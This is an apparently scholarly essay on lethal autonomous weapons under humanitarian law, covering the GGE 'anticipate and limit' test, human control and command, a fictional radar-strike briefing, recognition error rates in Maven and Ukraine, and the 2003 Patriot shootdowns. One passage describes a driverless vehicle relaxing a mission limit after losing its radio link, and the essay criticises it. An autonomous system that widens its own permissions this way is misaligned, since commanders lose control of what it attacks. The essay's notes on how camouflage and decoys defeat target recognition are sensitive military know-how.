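Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states may not use a LAWS if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The July 2026 draft kept this test, and the ICRC linked it to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The link is clearest for the requirement that effects can be limited, because Article 51 of Additional Protocol I already classes an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The requirement that effects can be anticipated follows from the rules on proportionality and precautions, which depend on the harm that attackers expect.

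The test concerns effects, so it requires functional understanding. This means knowing what a system will do, how often it errs and in which conditions, but not how it works internally. A commander passes if they can say what kinds of object the munition may strike, where, how many times, and with what likely harm to people nearby. They don't need to explain why it will choose one radar over another, and a commander who could explain that would still fail if they had no idea how often such choices go wrong.

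The two halves of the test work together. A commander who shrinks the search area until it contains only enemy transmitters has much less to anticipate. The December draft lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements as ways to keep effects foreseeable. But both halves are still needed, because limiting the area does nothing about an error the commander doesn't know of, and foreseeing a massacre does not satisfy the law.

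The drafts give no figure for how accurate the forecast must be. According to another United Nations transcript, Singapore told the group that the legal standard is forward-looking and doesn't require perfect prediction, and that lawyers assess a weapon's effects by its normal, intended or expected use. Canada suggested the wording "effects that can be reasonably anticipated". Normal use is a suitable standard for reviewing a type of weapon, but a commander judges one attack, on the facts of that day. The British delegate connected this to Article 57, which calls for judgements about the effects that attackers expect. A weapon that normally performs well can therefore be the wrong choice for a crowded district where nobody has tested it.

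At the same session, the ICRC said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. A munition that nobody can recall could therefore be lawful, but knowledge before launch becomes more important because the commander can't correct a bad forecast later.

States disagree about whether to make the test a separate rule. The United States could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting but objected to a new prohibition, which it considered unclear and already covered by existing law. Russia said it still did not understand exactly what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. In a further United Nations transcript, Australia noted that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings. The adopted report omits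 predictability and reliability, but negotiators may have to return to them because states agreed in November to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The existing rules on indiscriminate attacks and precautions still bind the parties to Additional Protocol I.

### The artillery officer's tables

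Gunners have long used weapons whose individual shots they cannot predict. Shells from the same gun, fired with the same settings, land in different places. Firing tables express this scatter as a probable error, the distance from the average point of impact within which half the shells fall. The scatter roughly follows a normal curve, so about 82 per cent of shells fall within two probable errors and about 96 per cent within three.

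Suppose the probable error in range is 20 metres and a hamlet begins 80 metres beyond the target. If the gunners have centred their fire on the target, roughly one shell in 300 will reach the hamlet. The officer can't say where the next shell will land, or whether a gust of wind or a slightly warmer charge sent the last one long, and no one asks for an explanation of each shell. But knowing the odds gives the officer a functional understanding of the weapon, which is enough to decide whether to fire, shift the aim or use another weapon.

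A munition with a fixed library of radar signals comes fairly close to this. Engineers can play recorded signals to its receiver, change them step by step and find out when it stops matching them to the library. Some of the results go out of date when the enemy changes its transmissions, but the engineers can repeat the test.

The comparison does not hold for software that has learned to recognise targets from examples. A shell's flight follows the laws of ballistics, so if the tables are accurate at ten and twelve kilometres, the officer can trust a value for eleven. No such law relates a neural network's error rate in one setting to its error rate in a similar one. Training has adjusted millions of the network's numbers to fit a set of images, and the patterns it relies on can stop working abruptly. Researchers have known since 2013 that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice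 can change a classifier's output. A munition that recognises lorries well on grass and on bare earth may fail on grass with patches of snow, and averaging the two good results would not reveal that failure.

Shells also scatter more or less independently around their average point, and an observer who sees the first few land can correct the aim. A learned system's errors tend to repeat, because every copy has the same software. An enemy can exploit this by painting, covering or rearranging the objects in a camera's view, whereas it can't alter the scatter of incoming shells.

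Many learned systems get worse gradually across most conditions, but their performance can still drop suddenly outside the tested range or between tested points, and a gradual decline in testing gives no warning of this. A commander who receives an error rate for such a system also needs to know how closely the tests covered conditions like the current ones. Where the tests leave a gap, the error rate should be recorded as unknown.

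### Nobody fully understands a missile either

An old objection to strict standards is that commanders have never fully understood their weapons. Horowitz and Scharre raise it against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and activists that in 2014 called for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have used weapons without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a stone can't be recalled once it is thrown. Because almost no past weapon meets the group's standard, it can't be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

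Their own proposal starts from weapons that armies already use without much controversy. They set out three standards for meaningful human control:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Developers design and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

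Horowitz and Scharre illustrate what the standards exclude by describing a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no information about the target or the consequences. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends wholly on sensors and computers, but the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge about the missile, the possible targets and the situation, and then makes a judgement.

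Not everyone involved in an attack needs to understand every part of it. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the staff who selected it, and each person is responsible for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre add that this reliance must not become blind trust. For an autonomous weapon, this means a commander may rely on engineers to measure the error rate, but still has to ask whether they measured it in conditions similar to those of the mission.

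This answers the demand for full knowledge, but it doesn't show that the usual level of knowledge will be enough for every new weapon. Horowitz and Scharre count missiles that can't be recalled after launch as controlled because trained operators clearly understand how they work in certain environments and where their limits lie. It is still unclear whether operators can understand learned target recognition that well. The consequences of a misjudgement also differ. If a crew picks a ship and misjudges how well the missile steers, the missile will usually miss, but if a commander misjudges how well a munition recognises vehicles, it may accurately hit a bus.

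Long service doesn't prove that a weapon is well understood either. Horowitz and Scharre note that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing their crews. A learned system tested in thousands of varied trials could be better understood in practice than an expensive older missile that few crews have fired. The useful comparison is between what people know about each weapon, whatever technology it contains.

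### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues think that "control" is the wrong goal for increasingly autonomous machines. They propose "meaningful human command", modelled on the military doctrine of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve that result. An earlier paper by Kate Devitt used the phrase differently, for a scheme of directives written in advance.

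Mission command normally depends on mutual trust and shared understanding. Proponents of "functional confidence" accept that a machine can't share that trust. They propose that the commander instead rely on it to do certain things within bounds that others have tested and certified, without supposing that it understands the mission as a soldier would. They say commanders must know these bounds before giving orders, and need realistic training with the machine to learn its limitations.

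Functional confidence differs less from meaningful human control than it seems to. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, but Horowitz and Scharre's standards allow a weapon that nobody can call back. Functional confidence would satisfy much of what Horowitz and Scharre ask for if the certified bounds covered the mission.

The two proposals differ more over prediction. Hepworth and colleagues say that their approach to machine initiative shapes the machine's choices through constraints and preferences rather than trying to predict its actions, which may be impossible. This meets the anticipate-and-limit test only if the constraints reliably hold. Commanders must be able to foresee the harm that any permitted action could do, even if they don't foresee every action the machine takes.

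A worked example from Hepworth and colleagues shows the difficulty. A driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital has orders to notify the commander and recommend a course of action if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle relaxes the limit and goes ahead. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway through it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should.

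Crossing a boundary after losing the radio link is reasonable in a rescue, where delay could kill the patient. In an attack, the same behaviour would let a munition leave its approved search area because the radio had failed and a radar lay just beyond the boundary. A lost link should never widen a weapon's permission to attack. The rescue vehicle may well have stayed within its certified performance, but an engineer's certified envelope is different from a commander's limit for one mission. A commander who trusted the certification could still be surprised when the vehicle crossed a mission limit. Before delegating, the commander must therefore know which limits the software can relax and under what conditions.

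Researchers also have no good way yet to check whether a person and a machine share an understanding. Hepworth and colleagues report that researchers measure only the person's understanding, mostly with questionnaires and rating scales, and that nobody has properly defined the machine's. A commander would learn more from a trial in which operators predict what the weapon will do in unfamiliar scenes and then compare their predictions with what it does.

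### Training and instructions

The December 2025 draft by the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, says that states should ensure people understand a system's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. States should do this through testing, including realistic simulations, and through training and instructions for operators and the chain of command. They should also provide interfaces that people can understand. The word "should" makes these provisions weaker than firm obligations. Much of this is familiar, because the American directive of 2012 already called for transparent interfaces, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and training for operators.

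During the last session, the Chair changed the wording on training to make clear that it covers the people who exercise control over the system, who may not be the same as those in the wider chain of command. Commanders need this training as much as operators do, because an operator who understands the weapon perfectly can't correct an order that gave it too large an area. If a munition has no radio link, its interface stops being useful at launch, so the planning screen is the most important one. It should show the target profile, the search area and any fault.

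Training goes out of date when the software changes. The December draft would have states review modifications that significantly affect how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. It would also stop a system from significantly altering its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Without that limit, a munition could alter its parameters on the way to its search area, making the commander's briefing wrong before it arrived.

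A state that buys the weapon abroad may also be unable to get its source code or training data. Shortly before the report's adoption, Turkey said that nothing in it requires states to share either, according to a United Nations transcript. A commander can manage without them if the seller supplies good test results. The buyer's legal reviewers may find it harder, because they have to judge whether the tests covered the right failures.

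### A briefing for the radar mission

The briefing below is for the radar hunt described earlier, with launch at ten o'clock and an air raid at half past twelve. The munition has no radio link. The details and figures are fictional, but a commander would need answers roughly this precise.

| Question | Answer for this mission |
|---|---|
| What will trigger an attack? | Any transmitter inside a box of 6 by 8 kilometres that matches one of four hostile radar types. If several match, the munition dives on the strongest signal. |
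| What else could match? | The regional airport's radar has a similar signal but stands 9 kilometres outside the box. We know of no civilian radar inside it. |
| What can the munition not detect? | People, vehicles and buildings. It will attack a matching radar in an empty field or beside a crowd. Families are leaving the district by the southern road, which crosses the box. |
| How often does it err? | In 240 trials against the four radar types, it attacked 221 times. In 400 trials against other transmitters, it attacked twice, both times an old marine radar at short range. |
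| Which conditions did the tests leave out? | Heavy jamming, and more than five transmitters at once. Intelligence staff expect about eight in the box. |
| What if the radar switches off? | Above 300 metres, the munition abandons its dive and searches again. Below that, it continues and may land up to 150 metres from the radar. |
| What if satellite navigation fails? | It can drift by up to a kilometre in ten minutes. It then stops searching and destroys itself in the air, so debris may fall outside the box. |
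| Can anyone stop it after launch? | No. If it finds no target, it destroys itself at a quarter past twelve. |
| Can we explain its choice afterwards? | Only in part. Engineers can replay signals that other sensors recorded, but the munition keeps no record that survives the strike. |
| Do the tests and training cover this version? | Yes for the software and signal library. The operator trained on both last month. |
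| What must the commander decide? | Whether to remove the southern road and a safety margin from the box, shorten the search or use a weapon with a video link. Also whether to wait for a test with eight transmitters. |

Given these answers, the commander shouldn't approve the flight as planned. The munition has performed well in trials, but it can't detect the families on the road, and nobody has tested it among so many transmitters. If it recognised vehicles by camera instead, the list of things that could match would be the hardest entry to complete, because no one can survey every lorry, bus and tractor that might drive into the box.

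## How well do targeting systems perform outside the test range?

The briefing for the radar mission relied on error rates from trials. Those rates are a fair guide when conditions resemble those of the trials. In several publicly documented cases, the accuracy of software that recognises targets in images fell to 30 per cent or lower when conditions changed.

### Why a good test score can fail in use

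Engineers test a recognition system on labelled images held back from training. These usually come from the same collection as the training images, and so from the same cameras, places and seasons. A high score therefore shows that the system performs well on images similar to those it was trained on.

The score is also an average across conditions, so it changes when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a system correctly labels 98 per cent of vehicles on dry ground and 25 per cent in snow. If 5 per cent of the test images show snow, the overall score is about 94 per cent. In a winter month when 80 per cent of images show snow, the same software scores about 40 per cent.

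Accuracy can also fall when the sensor changes. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article from the news site Defense One, describes a US Air Force test from 2021. An experimental program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was then accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from the result which mattered most. The figure is also Simpson's spoken estimate, not a published measurement.

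Weather and terrain caused the best-known failures of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on Maven came out in 2026, told The Wire China that its early training footage came largely from drones over the Middle East. In the Philippines the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine the software failed to recognise objects in snow. It also couldn't tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off, so analysts couldn't use it to assess damage, and an autonomous weapon with the same fault might attack a tank that had already been destroyed.

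Some uncrewed boats have a single camera, and Manson says that even one splash on the lens can make the software lose the ship it is tracking. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, contrast such failures with those of mechanical systems, which tend to fail in repeatable ways. They describe a recogniser that works very well in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage designed to confuse it. A single successful field demonstration may not reveal either weakness.

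Enemies also use camouflage and decoys to mislead targeting systems. Ihor Matviyuk, a director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate from the front, but the company has a commercial interest in giving a higher figure. Decoys cause the opposite error. A good decoy tank is built to match the target profile, so software that relies on shape will attack it unless another sensor detects that something is missing, such as engine heat. Camouflage usually leads to a missed target, whereas a decoy can draw a strike to a place the enemy has chosen, perhaps beside a block of flats.

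New types of vehicle cause both missed targets and false identifications. The software may fail to recognise a tank with an improvised metal cage over it. It may also classify an unfamiliar farm machine as a tank because the machine looks more like a tank than like anything else in the training set.

Jamming doesn't affect a camera's picture, but it can take a weapon outside the conditions it was tested in by making it drift over ground nobody planned for. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president. He expects electronic warfare to make satellite navigation impossible across all of Russia, as he says it already has in Ukraine, and Russia's long-range Shahed drones to start identifying targets with neural networks. Jamming would then lead armies to rely on image recognition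 on the flights where they are least able to monitor it. Jamming can affect a Harpy-type munition more directly, by filling the frequencies on which it detects radars.

A strike can also kill civilians when the software has identified the target correctly, for example if a farmer is towing away an abandoned armoured vehicle. The error is in assuming that whoever is with such a vehicle is an enemy, and better image recognition doesn't correct that assumption.

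The same thing can happen to a building. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. According to Air Force Times, the school had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the preliminary findings said that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from intelligence that predated the wall. The missile apparently went where it was sent, so target recognition did not fail. But a target profile for barracks could go out of date in the same way if a building's use changed and its roof still looked the same from above.

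### Confidence scores

Image-recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each label. In Simpson's account, the Air Force program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Both figures come from the second set-up, which was also a test and not combat. People sometimes misreport them as a fall from 90 per cent accuracy in the laboratory to 25 per cent in the field.

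A targeting system can give a high score to an object it was not trained to recognise because of how the software calculates the score. In a common design, the network gives each category it was trained on a raw number, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 100 per cent. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the only categories are tanks, lorries and buses, and a combine harvester produces raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0. The powers are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the score for "tank" is 54.6 divided by 58.3, or 94 per cent. The harvester resembles a tank more than a bus, but the formula cannot show that it is none of the three. Engineers can add a category for everything else, but the network learns that category from the clutter in its training images.

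A targeting system is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its labels are correct. For example, about 90 per cent of the labels it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. Engineers can rescale the scores until this holds for their test images, but it may no longer hold with a new sensor or in snow.

This weakens Sari's proposed safeguard, in which the weapon holds fire when its confidence is below a set level. If the 90 per cent confidence Simpson reported was typical of the program's wrong answers, a rule to hold fire below 85 per cent would not have stopped most of them. The threshold protects civilians only where testers have compared the confidence scores with the program's actual accuracy in similar conditions.

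### The published figures for Maven

Maven has an unusually long series of published figures, but nearly all of them are second-hand. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early figure from Defense One. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews Manson's book. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises a 2024 Bloomberg report that compared the software with human analysts.

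| Result | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% accurate | People, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle drones, a week into combat trials in the Middle East | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| Wrong more than half the time | Detections in the early deployments, after operators in Somalia had begun to find the software useful | Kraus, from Manson's research |
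| About 60%, against 84% for people | Objects identified correctly in tests, by the software and by analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from Bloomberg |
| Below 30% | The software's identification rate in bad weather or poor visibility | Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data in the Bloomberg report |
| 30% or lower | Accuracy in the Philippines after training for desert conditions | Manson, in The Wire China |
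| 10 to 30% | Detection scores in Ukraine before engineers retrained the software | Manson, in The Wire China |

The first two results could both be true even if they came from the same place. Suppose 50 vehicles pass under a drone. The software finds 40 of them and also marks 60 rocks, sheds and shadows as vehicles. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, yet 60 of its 100 detections are wrong. Those errors would waste an analyst's time, but an autonomous weapon could attack the objects it had misidentified.

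A detection rate also depends on whether testers count frames or objects. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), another interview with Manson, explains that the first algorithms in Somalia analysed each frame of video separately. Their markings flickered on and off as the software found an object in one frame and missed it in the next, and the operators soon stopped using them. If the software found a lorry in 60 of 100 frames, a tester could record either a 60 per cent detection rate by frame or one successful detection of the lorry.

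The comparison with people is the most useful line in the table, because Maven's team struggled for a long time to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than humans. According to Manson, the team had no human baseline and argued that the comparison was unfair, since software could search far more territory than any analyst and pass its findings to people for checking. That is a good defence of decision-support software, but not of a munition that has nobody to check its findings. Neither 60 nor 84 per cent is a false-positive rate, the figure a commander would most need.

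Manson's 2026 disclosures suggest that the drop in performance in poor conditions is a pattern, since it happened in green terrain as well as in snow. They also show that the drop was partly reversible. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the Americans gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their algorithms. Detection scores began to recover. But this took time, which an army that delegates attacks in the first days of a war won't have had. Tanks lined up on a road are also easier to find than tanks under nets in a wood.

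Manson also reports on attempts to put the software on weapons. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she investigated. Engineers had collected many images of Chinese ships, and in the summer of 2025 they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But late deliveries, rivalry between offices, and drone makers' preference for their own software hindered efforts to fit the algorithms to the drones. The figures in the table come mostly from analysis systems with satellite images and ample computing power, so they are a poor guide to how well a small drone would do the same work alone.

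Most of these figures date from 2024 or earlier, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so they don't describe the best software of late 2026. They do show that a system can lose half its accuracy or more when it moves to a new setting. A better score in the old setting is not enough to rule out a similar loss in a newer system.

### Two reported attacks in Ukraine

In August 2025 the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, still described both Russian and Ukrainian systems as mainly operator-driven, despite Russian claims of full autonomy. Two attacks that became public in 2026 seem to have involved more autonomy. The two attacks are supported by very different kinds of evidence.

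The earlier trial took place around mid-2024, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to New Scientist in June 2026. Chase Tactical's *Ukraine's AI 'Terminator' Drones Score First Autonomous Kills* reports that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a chosen area and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which their software found and attacked targets. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no video or connection, and that "everything it sees will be killed". The company has not repeated the trial.

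If that is accurate, people chose the place and time, and the drones did everything else. The target profile appears to have been close to "anything here", so recognition software had little to get wrong, because the users had already decided to treat the whole area as hostile. The Yugoslavia tribunal rejected that kind of reasoning about zones in the Milošević case.

The claim rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially fields no system that selects and attacks targets by itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, gives the death toll as at least two. Since the drones sent back no video, any count must come from another aircraft, soldiers on the ground or intercepted messages. It is not known how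 many of the ten drones hit anything, or whether any of the people killed were already wounded or trying to surrender.

Chase Tactical names Kokhanovskyy as the head of Aero Center, whose director said in March 2026 that an operator always commands the final strike. That statement and the account of the test can both be true if the test really was a single event. Together they suggest that the company now keeps an operator in command by choice and not because of a technical limit.

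In the second attack, on 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, and an explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, gives Ukrainian investigators' reasons for believing the drones were fully autonomous. The drones carried cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the wreckage, the investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. One held unencrypted pictures of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course, and code that experts say showed what kinds of target it would recognise and attack.

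Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. A missing antenna rules out ordinary radio control, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia recognised its module in the newspaper's photographs. This confirms which computer was on board, but not what it was doing. The evidence that the software selected a target is the code, and the published account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts for this. The reporters saw two drones that Ukrainian officials had recovered, but Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians.

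If the experts are right, an operator programmed a course to a particular petrol station, and the drone was to find a propane tank by itself on the approach. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. That is true of the tank, but they did choose the station. Whether the drone fits the UN expert group's characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon may depend on whether the station or the tank counts as the target, because the Chair excluded attacks on a specific target that people had chosen.

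According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there. It may have been heading for what its developers had trained it to find, so the three deaths are not evidence that it mistook one object for another. A direct hit on a propane tank could have killed more people, and better recognition would not have protected anyone from the decision to attack a petrol station in a city.

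Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. There may have been others. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Beskrestnov says that AI-driven V2U drones attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv that month. Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

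### Why field error rates are rarely known

Calculating the share of attacks that hit the wrong target requires knowing how many attacks took place and what each one struck. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine has the wreckage and the victims' names, while Russia has the launch records and the results of earlier trials, so neither can calculate the rate alone. An attacker usually can't reach a strike site behind enemy lines. According to Small Wars Journal, a weapon without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video.

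The surviving evidence is also biased. A drone that explodes as intended destroys its computer, so the best-preserved modules tend to come from drones that failed to explode. Missed targets are even harder to count, because a munition that flies over a camouflaged launcher without detecting it leaves no evidence of the miss.

Armed forces seldom publish any measurements they have. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from US Freedom of Information Act requests for years and that its budget is classified. This helps explain why some of the figures in the table came out years later, through a journalist's interviews. Secrecy has a real military purpose, since an enemy who learns that a system fails in snow or loses track of ships behind spray can take advantage of this. It also keeps the failures from the public and from other countries' commanders.

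Armies often count strikes without checking who was hit. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House tally of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war in 2026, or about 340 a day. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, while news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. Most of these attacks were not autonomous, because people approved the targets with the help of software. The problem would be the same for an autonomous weapon, since aerial video can show that a lorry is burning but it takes an investigation to establish who was driving it.

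### The case for machine guidance

Machine guidance is most clearly useful after a person has chosen the target. An operator steering a small drone by video can lose the picture in the last seconds, when jamming or terrain blocks the signal, and the drone then falls wherever it was heading. Software that has locked on to the chosen vehicle can finish the approach. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) describes Ukrainian units adopting such drones because they resist electronic interference, and Meduza says that this final stage is the only one where the two sides have used machine vision at scale. There is a good argument that this guidance spares bystanders as well as munitions. However, a drone's accuracy in hitting a target that a person chose is not evidence that software chooses targets well.

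There is less evidence on how well these systems select targets. During an American raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Manson describes this as the moment when even sceptics on the project began to change their minds. The detection shows that software can find people whom humans miss, but it is a single success from a period when more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

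Some of the project's members make larger claims, but these are guesses about what software would have done. One, who witnessed a case of friendly fire in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Another blamed delays to Maven for the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Kraus counters with a former Google engineer's complaint that people who promise saved lives "don't really specify how". The Patriot's friendly-fire incidents of 2003 show that automation doesn't rule out such mistakes. Still, software could prevent some of them, because analysts get tired watching hours of video. Software that reliably flagged a child near a target would save lives even if it were mediocre at finding tanks.

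Software also has the advantage that engineers can update every copy within days of fixing a fault and testing the fix, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one unit at a time. The recovery of Maven's scores in Ukraine is some evidence for this, although it also depended on a steady supply of new images from the same battlefield.

The setting may matter more than any of these advantages. Matviyuk thinks autonomous targeting works well in massive offensives against uncamouflaged targets. American planners make a similar argument about the Pacific. Manson was told that once merchant ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, software that can merely detect a vessel might be good enough, and a miss would hit water. Misses are more dangerous in a city, where they can hit people. The argument about the Pacific depends on every vessel having received the warning to leave, including any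 fishing boat with a broken radio.

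## Can a supervising operator catch the system's errors?

Armies rarely know how often a weapon errs in the field, so an obvious safeguard is to have a person watch it who can stop it. The commander of the radar hunt could have chosen this safeguard, because one alternative in the briefing was a weapon with a video link. Its operator might have seen the displaced families beside the radar at noon and called off the dive.

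To stop a mistaken attack, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, know enough to disagree with the system, have time to act, and have the authority and the means to stop it. If, for example, an operator meets each of these four conditions nine times out of ten when the earlier ones hold, that operator stops only about 66 per cent of mistaken attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

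The Patriot air-defence system can run in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Its automatic mode also gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

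At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it through IFF (identification friend or foe), which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

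*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the battery's crew had followed the rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode, which every coalition aircraft also used. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they should have reflected what Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

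The crew noticed the track and were free to hold fire, but they had almost no independent information to check the software's classification against. Their IFF query added little, because the software already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

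Commanders responded by switching the launchers to standby, according to Hawley. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to recheck each target. On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

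*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports a different account from US Central Command, in which a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, and headquarters and then a second battery made the same mistake. Each one's report made the others "increasingly confident", and headquarters ordered two launches. Agreement between two batteries is weak confirmation if the same fault can mislead both.

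Hawley's account and Central Command's differ on whether anyone meant to fire. In Hawley's account, the director lost control of the system by forgetting, or never knowing, which mode it was in, while in Central Command's, people had control and used it wrongly. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the missile in flight, but he considers this hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

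### What the Patriot investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same period.

That imbalance explains much of the danger. Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 flights is a low rate, about one in 20,000, but American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. A crew could serve throughout the war without seeing a false alarm and still have good reason to doubt the next alarm.

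The Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". It also criticised the largely automatic operation, which would have suited a heavy missile attack but not conditions with many friendly aircraft overhead. It called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

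Hawley, who led the Army's study of the human side, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that operational tests had already shown the software tended to misclassify aircraft. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training never included the warnings. An Army board criticised that training for its "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

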